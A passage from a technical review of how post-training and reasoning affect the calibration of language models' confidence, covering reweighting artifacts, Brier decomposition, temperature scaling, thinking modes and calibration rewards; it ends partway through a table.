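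The larger model is better calibrated on the raw scores and worse after reweighting, which Yang and colleagues call a ranking reversal. They report reversals in 0% to 53% of the comparisons between small and large models, depending on the view, the metric and the way of reading confidence. Reversals were also common between thinking and non-thinking modes. They found 265 reversals in all 720 comparisons, and 122 held in at least 95% of bootstrap samples. They conclude that much of the apparent advantage of stronger models comes from accuracy, and recommend the distribution-aligned view as the default.

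The published tables contain errors that affect the comparison by size. The GPT-OSS rows repeat scores from the comparison of high and low reasoning effort, so they don't match the two sizes to each other. With stated confidence, the two Qwen2.5 models have identical reweighted scores on GPQA, and also on LiveBench. For reweighted ECE with stated confidence, the tables show five reversals and these two ties in 15 comparisons, but the reported 53% implies eight reversals. The reported rates may still be correct, but readers can't reproduce them from the tables.

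### What matching does to a perfectly calibrated model

A fair correction should not make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated, but reweighting can. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with confidence 0.9 and gets 90 right. To lower its accuracy to 0.7, each right answer gets a weight of 0.78 and each wrong answer a weight of 3. The model's confidence is still 0.9, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.2. A second model that has confidence 0.7 and gets 70 right needs no reweighting and keeps its ECE of 0.

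The instance-aligned view also fails, but in the other direction. Suppose the 70 questions the second model got right are all among the first model's 90. Both models are then right on 70 questions and wrong on 10, so their accuracy on those 80 questions is 87.5%.

| Treatment | ECE, confidence 0.9 | ECE, confidence 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0 | 0 |
| Stronger model reweighted to 0.7 | 0.20 | 0 |
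| Weaker model reweighted to 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Shared outcomes only | 0.025 | 0.175 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, yet the choice of treatment determines which one looks miscalibrated. Reweighting can also reverse a correct ranking. If the weaker model's confidence were 0.75, its raw ECE would be 0.05 and the stronger model would rightly rank first. Reweighting would put the stronger model last, with an ECE of 0.20 against 0.05.

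The problem also affects models whose confidence varies between answers. If a calibrated model has confidence $c$ in an answer, the odds that the answer is right are $c/(1-c)$. Reweighting multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two weights, here 0.78/3, or about 0.26. Weighted accuracy is then 0.70 for answers with confidence 0.9 and 0.21 for answers with confidence 0.5. The model looks overconfident at every confidence level except 0 and 1.

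Sorting forecasts by outcome can make a well-calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a storm on 100 days, and storms come on 30 of them. Someone who checks only the stormy days will find that the forecaster gave a 30% chance to storms that all happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) concludes that sorting forecasts by the outcome is problematic, but sorting them by the forecast is not. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) likewise recommends grouping forecasts by their predicted value and averaging the outcomes in each group, as a reliability diagram does.

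Yang and colleagues justify the weights by analogy with causal inference, where researchers might reweight patients so that treated and untreated groups have the same mix of ages. But age is fixed before treatment, whereas whether an answer is right depends on the model and is one of the two things calibration compares. As they state, the method assumes that confidence among right answers, and among wrong answers, stays comparable when accuracy shifts. A calibrated model breaks this assumption, because on harder questions it becomes less confident in all its answers, including the right ones.

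If the stronger model's confidence is constant and it isn't underconfident, reweighting raises its ECE by exactly its lead in accuracy. On TriviaQA, the 72B Qwen model led by 30.3 points, and its ECE rose by 19.4. Yang and colleagues also compared the two Qwen models on tasks with partial credit. Reweighting shifted the ECE comparison against the 72B model by 8.9 points on instruction following, where it led by 11.0 points in score, and by 16.5 points on programming, where it led by 21.5. All three shifts are smaller than the method could produce in a perfectly calibrated model. Reversals were much rarer when the two accuracies differed by less than 10 points.

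A reversal therefore doesn't show that the raw ranking was wrong. But when a stronger model keeps its advantage after reweighting, the result is fairly secure, because reweighting usually disadvantages stronger models. With stated confidence on MMLU-Pro, the larger Llama model's ECE was 28.8 points lower than the smaller one's before reweighting and 17.4 points lower after.

The candidate-aligned view doesn't select or weight answers by outcome, so this objection doesn't apply to it. But it measures how well models judge a mixed pool of answers, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who the prompt attributes it to.

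### Measuring difficulty independently

A better way to equalise accuracy is to change the questions. If a tuned model gets 80% of a test right and the base model 70%, the researcher can give the tuned model harder questions until it also gets about 70% right. A calibrated model will lower its confidence on these questions and keep an ECE near zero, while a model that is always 95% confident will have an ECE of about 0.25. The researcher has to measure difficulty independently of the models being compared, for example by the number of steps in an arithmetic problem or the share of other models that fail the question. Picking the questions that the tuned model got wrong would select by outcome again.

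LifeEval, the life-expectancy test from Michael and colleagues, has such a measure. A model's guess must fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age at death, depending on the version of the test. US life tables give the best achievable chance of success for each question, regardless of how the models perform. The table shows averages for the easiest and hardest versions.

| Allowed error | Average confidence | Actual chance of being right |
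|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models were overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues explain it as regression to the mean. In their account, confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when difficulty changes.

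They also estimated how much each model's overconfidence grows with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence follows difficulty perfectly. A model that always made the best guess and never changed its confidence would have a slope of 1. The six chat models averaged 0.73, with Claude Haiku 3 reaching 0.996, and the five reasoning models averaged 0.17.

Because of the hard-easy effect, tuning that makes a model more confident may lower its ECE on an easy test, where the base model was underconfident, and raise it on a hard one. This may partly explain why Oh and Hwang found that ECE fell after tuning. To control for the effect, researchers can divide the questions into bands of difficulty and plot each model's confidence minus accuracy against its accuracy in each band. They can then compare two checkpoints at equal accuracy. However, difficulty varies between models, since a question can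 be hard for a base model because of its format but easy for the tuned one.

### Splitting the Brier score

Another option is to leave the questions alone and separate the parts of the score. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard split of the Brier score in 1973. Group the answers by confidence, so that group $b$ has $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, confidence $c_b$ and accuracy $a_b$, and let $a$ be the overall accuracy. Then

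$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(c_b - a_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(a_b - a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The calibration term is a squared version of ECE. The discrimination term is large when the groups differ in accuracy, which means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The uncertainty term depends only on accuracy.

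Here is the split for the ten answers from the start of the report, of which six were right.

| Confidence in the three groups | Calibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 | 0.152 | 0.015 | 0.24 | 0.377 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Saturating the confidence worsens only the calibration term. If a model's accuracy is 60%, giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 removes the calibration error but also all the discrimination. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* warns that trivial recalibration methods like this can look state-of-the-art if a paper reports calibration without also reporting how good the predictions are.

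The uncertainty term explains why raw Brier scores favour accurate models. It falls from 0.24 at 60% accuracy to 0.09 at 90%, which improves the score by 0.15 even if the other two terms stay the same. The calibration term also depends on accuracy, because it falls if accuracy rises while confidence stays at 0.95. It has the same upward bias from noise as ECE.

AUROC doesn't depend directly on the share of right answers, since it compares one right answer with one wrong one. It can still change when accuracy does, because training changes which questions a model gets wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has confidence 1 on 40 questions, 0.5 on another 40 and 0 on the last 20. It gets 60 right, and its AUROC is 0.92. Training then raises both its accuracy and its confidence on the last 20 questions from 0 to 0.5. The model now gets 70 right and is still perfectly calibrated, but its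 AUROC falls to 0.79, because it no longer makes any mistakes with confidence 0, which were the easiest to tell apart from right answers.

### Base models against instruct models

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six pairs of base and instruct models and found that ECE rose after tuning, even though average accuracy also rose. Higher accuracy should lower ECE in an overconfident model.

Higher accuracy can raise ECE in one way. If tuning makes a well-calibrated base model 4 points more accurate without changing its confidence, the model becomes underconfident by 4 points. If the instruct model's average confidence exceeds its average accuracy, this can't be why its ECE rose, which is a good reason to report both averages as well as ECE.

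*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) provides the cleanest case. It compares the 33-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model with Vicuna v1.3, a version of Llama fine-tuned on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Both models answered MMLU questions with five examples in the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
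|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 33B | 57.8% | 58.0% | 0.3 points |
| Vicuna 33B | 58.6% | 76.3% | 17.7 points |

Vicuna is more accurate by less than a point, but its confidence is 18 points higher, so nearly all the change in calibration comes from confidence. No matching or reweighting is necessary. Vicuna had no preference tuning, so this is also evidence that SFT alone can cause overconfidence.

He and colleagues found that, averaged over seven tasks, every aligned Llama model had a higher ECE than its base model. In the larger models, the accuracy gap shrank or reversed, but the calibration gap remained. They also followed two 7B lineages through tuning and found that confidence rose at each stage, whether accuracy rose or fell. The ECE pattern had exceptions on individual tasks. Without examples in the prompt, some base models were underconfident, and their aligned versions sometimes had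 the lower ECE.

Their explanation is that tuning teaches a model two things at once: what form an answer should take and which answer to give. With $F$ standing for the form of the answer, the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

Ideally, tuning would change only the second factor. To test whether this is possible, they fine-tuned the 13B Llama on a simple task with options written as "(A)" and "(B)". When they trained it only on the opening bracket, it learned the answer format, and its accuracy, confidence and ECE on MMLU without examples were close to those of the base model with examples. When they trained it on the letter, with or without the bracket, it became overconfident. This is a small experiment on one model, but it shows that a model can learn the format of an answer without becoming overconfident.

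### What one temperature can repair

If tuning mostly raises overall confidence, lowering overall confidence should correct much of the resulting miscalibration. Temperature scaling does this after training. It applies the temperature formula from sampling to the probabilities of the answer options, usually with a temperature $T$ chosen to fit a set of questions with known answers. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With four options at 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the top probability to 0.68. The order of the options never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

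Kadavath and colleagues tried this on models they trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The models looked very badly calibrated at first, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. They show the results only as curves, so the size of the remaining error is unclear.

The rescaling uses the same number for every question, so it can't add information about which answers are right. If the rescaled confidence matches accuracy across the whole range, the tuned model's probabilities must already have separated answers likely to be right from those unlikely to be. RLHF had distorted the scale of the probabilities without erasing that information. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) makes a similar point in its title.

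Tuning may still have lost information even if adjusting the temperature restores calibration. A model could put 0.99 on its top answer to every question and be right 60% of the time. The right temperature would lower its confidence to 0.60 and its ECE to zero, but its confidence would still be the same for right and wrong answers. To find out whether information was lost, researchers have to compare discrimination before and after tuning, which Kadavath and colleagues didn't report. The adjustment is also made outside the model, so users who see the original probabilities still see an overconfident model.

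A temperature that works on average can fail on particular subjects. He and colleagues applied the same value of 2.5 to Llama 2 70B Chat on the 57 subjects of MMLU. ECE fell in 42 subjects and rose in 15. In professional law it fell from 0.313 to 0.077, while in jurisprudence it rose from 0.072 to 0.235. Some of the smaller changes are probably noise, since many subjects have only about 100 questions. But all 15 subjects that got worse started with an ECE below 0.16, and they include marketing, sociology and high school psychology. The hard-easy effect would predict this pattern. If a model is overconfident mainly on hard subjects, a correction large enough for those subjects makes it underconfident on easy ones.

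Heavier training may harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix, as Kadavath and colleagues warned. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues describe a "non-calibratable regime" that models enter when developers keep fine-tuning them for performance. The researchers add a penalty on ECE during training to keep calibration error low in that regime.

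When labelled questions are scarce, the base model can be the reference instead. He and colleagues used five questions per task to choose the temperature that brought the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's. Unlike a fixed temperature, this improved calibration on all seven tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, found that differences in accuracy can bias this approach. Where the two models choose different answers, the base model's confidence understates how often the tuned model is right. Including those questions pushes the temperature too high and makes the tuned model underconfident, so their method uses only questions on which the models agree. *SupportCal* (2026) also includes the disagreements but gives them less weight, and reports lower average ECE in nearly all its tests on medical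 and mathematical questions.

Questions on which both models give the same answer are also useful for comparing training stages. The researcher can select these questions without knowing which answers are right. Both models have the same accuracy on them, so accuracy can't explain any difference in average confidence. The models also have the same right and wrong answers to rank, so a lower AUROC for the tuned model would suggest that tuning had lost information. However, the set isn't suitable for measuring either model's calibration. Agreement is itself a sign that an answer is right, so even a perfectly calibrated model will tend to look underconfident on these questions.

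## Separating reasoning training from reasoning before the answer

Researchers usually let a reasoning-trained model write at length before it answers, while the instruct model it is compared with writes a few sentences or nothing. If the reasoning model then looks better calibrated, there are three possible causes. Training may have improved its judgment of its own answers. The written reasoning may have helped, in which case the instruct model might have gained just as much from reasoning at the same length. Or the reasoning model may have got more answers right, which lowers the ECE of any overconfident model.

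### What happens to the answer's probability

A model that reasons first settles on its answer while reasoning, so by the time it reaches the answer line it is mostly copying. With $x$ the question, $z$ the written reasoning and $y$ the answer, the model's probability of giving answer $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

The answer's token probability after one piece of reasoning measures only how likely the answer is given that reasoning. Suppose a model works through a problem ten times and concludes 42 in six runs and 48 in four. It might give its conclusion a probability of 0.99 on the answer line in every run, even though only 60% of the runs reach 42.

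Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured token confidence in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after RLVR. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model was right 63% of the time and its ECE was 0.36, which is consistent with an average confidence of about 0.99. When confidence is that close to 1, ECE is nearly equal to the error rate. The tiny differences in confidence still helped somewhat to separate right answers from wrong ones on HotpotQA (AUROC 0.72), but barely did on maths (0.52).

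Agreement among samples is still usable if the model reasons afresh for each one, because the samples then cover both factors in the formula. It measures the same thing with and without reasoning, although the theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gives no reason to expect good calibration after reasoning. Stated confidence and P(True) are also comparable if the researcher asks for them in the same words and at the same point.

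Another option is to read confidence from the activations at the point where the reasoning ends. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a linear probe there was much better calibrated on factual questions than the model's stated confidence. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B to state the probe's estimate lowered its ECE from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar datasets and from 0.542 to 0.113 on others. The activations evidently contained information about the model's reliability that was missing from its stated confidence. Similarly, Kirichenko and colleagues found doubts in models' reasoning that were missing from their final answers.

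### A grid of checkpoints and modes

A researcher can separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of reasoning before the answer by running every checkpoint twice, once answering directly and once reasoning first. These invented ECE values show why the extra runs matter.

| | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| After RLVR | 0.25 | 0.14 |

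The whole improvement of 0.06 between the old checkpoint's direct answers (0.20) and the new checkpoint's reasoned ones (0.14) came from reasoning, while training made calibration worse in both modes. Researchers usually compare only these two cells and so attribute the improvement to training. They should also report accuracy for each cell, since reasoning raises accuracy far more on some tasks than on others.

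Both checkpoints need the same token limit, set high enough that few replies reach it. Even then, one checkpoint may generate three times as much text as the other. To check whether length matters, the researcher can cut the reasoning at fixed lengths, force an answer, and compare the checkpoints at each length.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran nearly this grid on Olmo 3 7B in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* AI2 trained the model's Think lineage to reason and published a checkpoint after each training stage (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning). The researchers ran all three checkpoints both normally and with an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, which makes the model answer immediately. They measured output diversity, not calibration, by comparing the meanings of 16 replies to each prompt.

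SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity on average over 15 tasks, while DPO and reinforcement learning each changed it by about 4 points. Suppressing the reasoning didn't restore diversity at any stage, so the loss was in the weights rather than a side effect of the format. Comparing one reasoning model with one direct model could not have shown this.

Using this design to study calibration would require some changes. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6, which would inflate agreement between samples. Suppressing the reasoning also lowered accuracy, by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on geometry problems, and they describe the empty block as outside the models' training distribution. Poor calibration in that mode might therefore reflect an unfamiliar format. Olmo 3's Instruct models can't serve as a control for reasoning training, because they start from the Think model's SFT checkpoint.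 The "RL-Zero" models are more useful, since AI2 applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no SFT or DPO in between.

### Slow thinking and stated confidence

Yoon and colleagues gave reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts the same instructions, which were to work out an answer, reason about how sure they were, and choose one of ten confidence ranges. All were built on models with about 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models did better in 33 of 36 settings.

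Two of the six datasets are a good control because they consist of factual questions on which reasoning hardly changes accuracy. On one of them, NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4 but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246), so higher accuracy can't explain its better calibration.

The published scores for QwQ and for Qwen3 in thinking mode are identical on every dataset, although these are different models, so one set is presumably a copying error. Leaving Qwen3 out changes the tally to 27 of 30, which hardly weakens the finding, but the paper's comparison of Qwen3's two modes is unreliable.

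The follow-up experiments come close to testing every combination of reasoning training and reasoning before the answer in two related models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The researchers stopped R1-Distill from reasoning before it answered. They also showed the instruct model three examples of R1-Distill's "slow thinking", in which a model tries alternatives, expresses doubt and backtracks.

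| Model | Reasoning | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Ordinary | 0.135 | 0.309 |
| Instruct | Slow, prompted by examples | 0.091 | 0.269 |
| R1-Distill | None | 0.150 | 0.359 |
| R1-Distill | Slow | 0.042 | 0.195 |

Without its reasoning, R1-Distill was no better calibrated than the instruct model. Slow thinking improved both models' calibration, but R1-Distill's improved more. Its advantage therefore depended on the reasoning it wrote, though training seems to have made it better at writing or using that reasoning. The examples alone lowered GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.029, the same as GLM-Z1's. Examples can also teach a model which confidence levels to use, so some of these gains may have little to do with better thinking.

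Yoon and colleagues then edited R1-Distill's reasoning. Removing the explicit discussion of confidence had little effect. Removing the alternatives and backtracking raised ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161, but the edited text kept only the steps that supported the final answer. A model given a one-sided argument for its own answer will naturally be more confident. The experiment shows that stated confidence responds to doubts expressed in the reasoning, but not that backtracking gives the model better information about whether it is right.

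R1-Distill learned its reasoning by imitation, so these results are not direct evidence about RLVR. The same tables include a closer comparison, between R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Skywork's OR1-Preview, which is the same model with further reinforcement learning. OR1-Preview's ECE was slightly higher (0.052 versus 0.042 on TriviaQA, and 0.219 versus 0.195 on NonambigQA), but its AUROC was also about 0.01 higher on both. With 1,000 questions in each set, these differences are small enough to be noise.

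### Switching modes inside one model

Some models can answer with or without extended thinking. Switching between the modes keeps the weights fixed, so it measures the effect of reasoning at inference but not how reasoning training changed the weights. The non-thinking mode of a model that has learned both may also differ from an ordinary instruct model.

Yang and colleagues compared thinking and non-thinking modes in Qwen3, and high and low reasoning effort in GPT-OSS. When they measured confidence by what the model stated, the calibration ranking reversed in up to 60% of comparisons after they reweighted answers to equalise accuracy, and in up to 50% when they kept only questions with the same outcome in both modes. When they measured confidence by agreement among samples, the ranking reversed in 65% of comparisons when both modes judged the same pool of answers. Reweighting can make even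 a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident, so these rates don't show that the benefits of thinking are illusory.

The unadjusted scores are more informative. Across the four model pairs in the published tables, more thinking lowered the ECE of stated confidence in all 12 comparisons on reasoning tasks, although three of the reductions were under half a point. On factual questions, more thinking raised ECE in six of eight comparisons.

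The results for Qwen3-32B suggest why. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the model's average confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level and is an upper limit on it otherwise.

| Question set | Accuracy, thinking off → on | ECE, off → on | Implied confidence, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (facts) | 31.3% → 41.6% | 0.376 → 0.528 | 69% → 94% |
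| TriviaQA (facts) | 54.1% → 64.5% | 0.251 → 0.289 | 79% → 93% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 51.5% → 67.7% | 0.392 → 0.319 | 91% → 100% |
| LiveBench (reasoning) | 47.0% → 85.5% | 0.445 → 0.117 | 92% → 97% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic) | 76.6% → 88.6% | 0.181 → 0.105 | 95% → 99% |

Confidence seems to have risen on all five sets. ECE fell only where accuracy rose more than confidence, as on LiveBench, where accuracy rose by 38.5 points. On the factual sets, accuracy rose by about 10 points and confidence by considerably more.

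Other studies also find that longer reasoning increases confidence. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, report that reasoning models often state confidence above 85% even when wrong, and that deeper reasoning makes the overconfidence worse. Asking models to review their own reasoning improved calibration in o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yoon and colleagues added "Wait," to the end of the thinking to prolong it, but found no consistent improvement.

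*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) likewise found that larger reasoning budgets produced more overconfidence. The models had to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models got 48.7% right, while models that could search for evidence got 89.3%. If a model lacks a fact, more reasoning can't supply it but can produce more arguments for a guess. However, a model could fail this test and still be well calibrated about its own answers.

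### Training with a reward for correctness alone

Damani and colleagues tested RLVR itself by training the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on HotpotQA or on maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on maths in a similar way. Both teams measured stated confidence on the kind of question used in training and on other kinds.

| Starting model and training data | Accuracy, trained kind | ECE, trained kind | Accuracy, other kinds | ECE, other kinds |
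|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (Damani) | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths (Damani) | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths (Lee) | 41.2% → 56.9% | 0.54 → 0.40 | 43.5% → 47.6% | 0.49 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths (Lee) | 55.6% → 66.6% | 0.42 → 0.32 | 51.4% → 47.2% | 0.34 → 0.48 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B, maths (Lee) | 33.2% → 59.5% | 0.63 → 0.35 | 46.0% → 40.5% | 0.44 → 0.53 |

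In every row, ECE fell on the type of question used in training and rose on the other types. A researcher who tested only maths after maths training would conclude that RLVR improves calibration.

In the first row, ECE and the Brier score after training were both 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 elsewhere, equal to the model's error rate in each case, and AUROC was 0.50. The model was evidently stating about 100% confidence for nearly every answer. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, so the base model's was at most 93% on either kind of question. Confidence therefore rose by at least about 7 points on both, and on HotpotQA a 23-point gain in accuracy hid the rise.

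Training may not have caused all of this, because the two models had different prompts. The researchers asked the base model to analyse its confidence as it reasoned. The RLVR model's prompt didn't mention confidence, and they obtained a number by adding text such as "My verbalized confidence in my answer" to the end of its reply. When they instead asked the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty after answering, its ECE on other kinds of question was 0.39, about the same as the base model's 0.40. That prompt was more detailed than the base model's, so this comparison isn't fair either, but the 0.06 rise in ECE that training appeared to cause is no larger than the effect of the prompt. The rises of 0.14 for Qwen3-8B and 0.09 for the distilled Llama are harder to dismiss. Accuracy fell in both models, but by only 4 and 5 points.

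Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, where they read confidence from activations instead of asking the model to state it. They trained an R1-distilled Qwen 7B model on maths with GRPO and fitted a small confidence probe to the model before training and another after. On maths, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 62.1% and ECE rose from 0.101 to 0.130. Positive calibration error, which counts only the overconfident bins, stayed at about 0.065, so the extra error was, on average, underconfidence. On science, logic and programming questions, ECE fell. RLVR may therefore inflate the confidence a model states while leaving the internal signal largely intact. However, fitting a separate probe to each checkpoint can also correct some of the damage the probe is meant to measure.

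### Adding a reward for calibration

Damani and colleagues also tried to repair the reward. Their method, RLCR, has the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtracts the Brier score from the reward for correctness. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \big[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2\,\big]$$

which is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The choice of scoring rule matters here. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with $p = 0.5$ would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 would earn 0.

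RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary RLVR. The paper then tested each reward with and without the written analysis of uncertainty that follows the answer. The table gives ECE on the other kinds of question and, in brackets, the average number of tokens per reply.

| Reward in training | No analysis | With analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.46 (142) | 0.39 (221) |
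| Correctness and calibration | 0.26 (179) | 0.21 (300) |

This experiment applies the grid to one part of the reasoning. Changing the training reward lowered ECE by 0.18 to 0.20, about three times as much as adding the analysis, which lowered it by 0.05 to 0.07. The RLCR model without an analysis was much better calibrated than the ordinary RLVR model with one, and it wrote less.

### Do accuracy and calibration pull against each other?

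Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence is built into RLVR. Take a question on which answer A is right with probability 0.6, as far as the model can tell, and answer B with probability 0.4. If the model gives A a share $s$ of the time and B otherwise, its expected reward is

$$0.6\,s + 0.4\,(1 - s) = 0.4 + 0.2\,s$$

which is highest when it always answers A. Agreement among its samples is then 100%, although A is right only 60% of the time. The paper puts the point more strongly, stating that the best policy must put all its probability on a single correct response. That goes too far, because spreading the probability over several correct responses earns the same reward. The argument also applies only to confidence taken from the model's own probabilities or samples, since a correctness reward ignores the number the model states.

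They then ask what happens if training also rewards calibration. For one question, let $R$ be 1 if a sampled response is right and 0 otherwise, $\phi$ the confidence attached to that response, $c$ the average confidence, and $\ell$ the calibration loss. The alignment between the two training directions, measured in a geometry suited to probability distributions, is

$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R, \phi)$$

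When the model is overconfident, raising $c$ increases the loss, so the derivative is positive. If the model is also more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones, the covariance is positive and the whole expression is negative. Lowering average confidence then means making confident responses rarer, which are the responses most likely to be right.

This result doesn't contradict the proof behind RLCR. Ma and colleagues describe the direction of a single training step, while Damani and colleagues describe the optimum. Two goals can have the same optimum even if they conflict during training. The conflict disappears if the model is underconfident on the question or equally confident in all its responses.

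The conflict reduces accuracy by different amounts in different experiments. RLCR was 0.9 and 0.2 points less accurate than ordinary RLVR in Damani and colleagues' experiments. In Lee and Lee's experiments, it was 2.0 points less accurate with Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 points less accurate with the distilled Llama. Ma and colleagues avoid the conflict by rewarding the reasoning tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration. Their method, DCPO, matched GRPO's accuracy on five maths benchmarks and reduced Qwen3-8B's average ECE from 0.435 to 0.128. Stated confidence can still cluster at a few values after such training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) added a fine-tuning step before DCPO, and the rank correlation between average confidence and accuracy across maths datasets rose from 0.619 to 0.976.

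The evidence that ordinary GRPO damaged Qwen3-8B's calibration is weaker. Overconfidence (positive calibration error) rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, sampled eight times each. A change of 0.05 on so few problems could easily be chance, though the steady rise in average confidence during training probably isn't. The model also ran in non-thinking mode, so the result doesn't show how long reasoning affects calibration. If confidence was measured from the probability of the answer's tokens, some of the rise may only mean that the trained model committed to its answer earlier in its reply.

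### Where the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compared large reasoning models, after long reasoning, with instruct models that were already very overconfident. Damani and colleagues compared a small model after RLVR with its base model, and its replies on HotpotQA averaged only 92 tokens, far too few for long reasoning. Long reasoning can improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence even if training with a correctness-only reward doesn't improve it or makes it worse. Reasoning models can also be overconfident, as Mei and colleagues found, and still be less overconfident than instruct models, as Yoon and colleagues found. Even R1-Distill rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

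On TriviaQA, thinking lowered Qwen3-32B's ECE from 0.207 to 0.063 in Yoon and colleagues' tables but raised it from 0.251 to 0.289 in Yang and colleagues'. The first result may be the copying error. If not, the way the researchers asked for confidence could explain the difference. Yoon and colleagues had the model reason about its confidence and choose from ten described ranges in the same reply, whereas Yang and colleagues showed it the finished response in a new prompt and asked for a number from 0 to 100. Running both prompts with thinking on and off would settle this with little effort.

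The conflict over distilled models and factual questions is harder to explain. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that on factual tasks, SFT on reasoning often makes calibration worse than in instruct models, and reinforcement learning then partly restores it. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had only the SFT, yet Yoon and colleagues found it better calibrated than the instruct model on both factual sets, even without the explicit discussion of confidence. Model size may matter, since they also found that reasoning models' advantage grew with size.

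The evidence for the right-hand side of the U is weaker than the evidence for the left. It includes comparisons of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 with instruct models, but neither R1 nor o1 was trained from the distilled models that form the bottom of the U. Olmo 3's Think lineage, by contrast, went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence. Measuring stated confidence and agreement at each of its checkpoints, with and without reasoning, would show whether the U appears in a single lineage.

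## Setting up a probe comparison

A truth probe doesn't need the model to answer questions, so refusals and confidence binning mostly don't matter. But the researcher has to choose the statements and their labels, the prompt, the token position, the layer, the scaling of the activations and the type of probe. Any of these choices can create a difference between two checkpoints or hide one.

### Frozen and refitted probes

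A researcher can train a probe on one checkpoint, usually the base model, and apply it unchanged to another. This frozen probe tests whether the two models share a truth direction. A researcher can also train a new probe on each checkpoint. These refitted probes test whether a linear classifier can still recover the truth from each model, even if the direction differs between them.

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. In the base model, the first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 1 for statements about Europe and −1 for statements about Asia. The base model's probe uses the sign of the first coordinate. Tuning then rotates all the activations by 90°.

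| Statement | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| True, Europe | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| True, Asia | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| False, Europe | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
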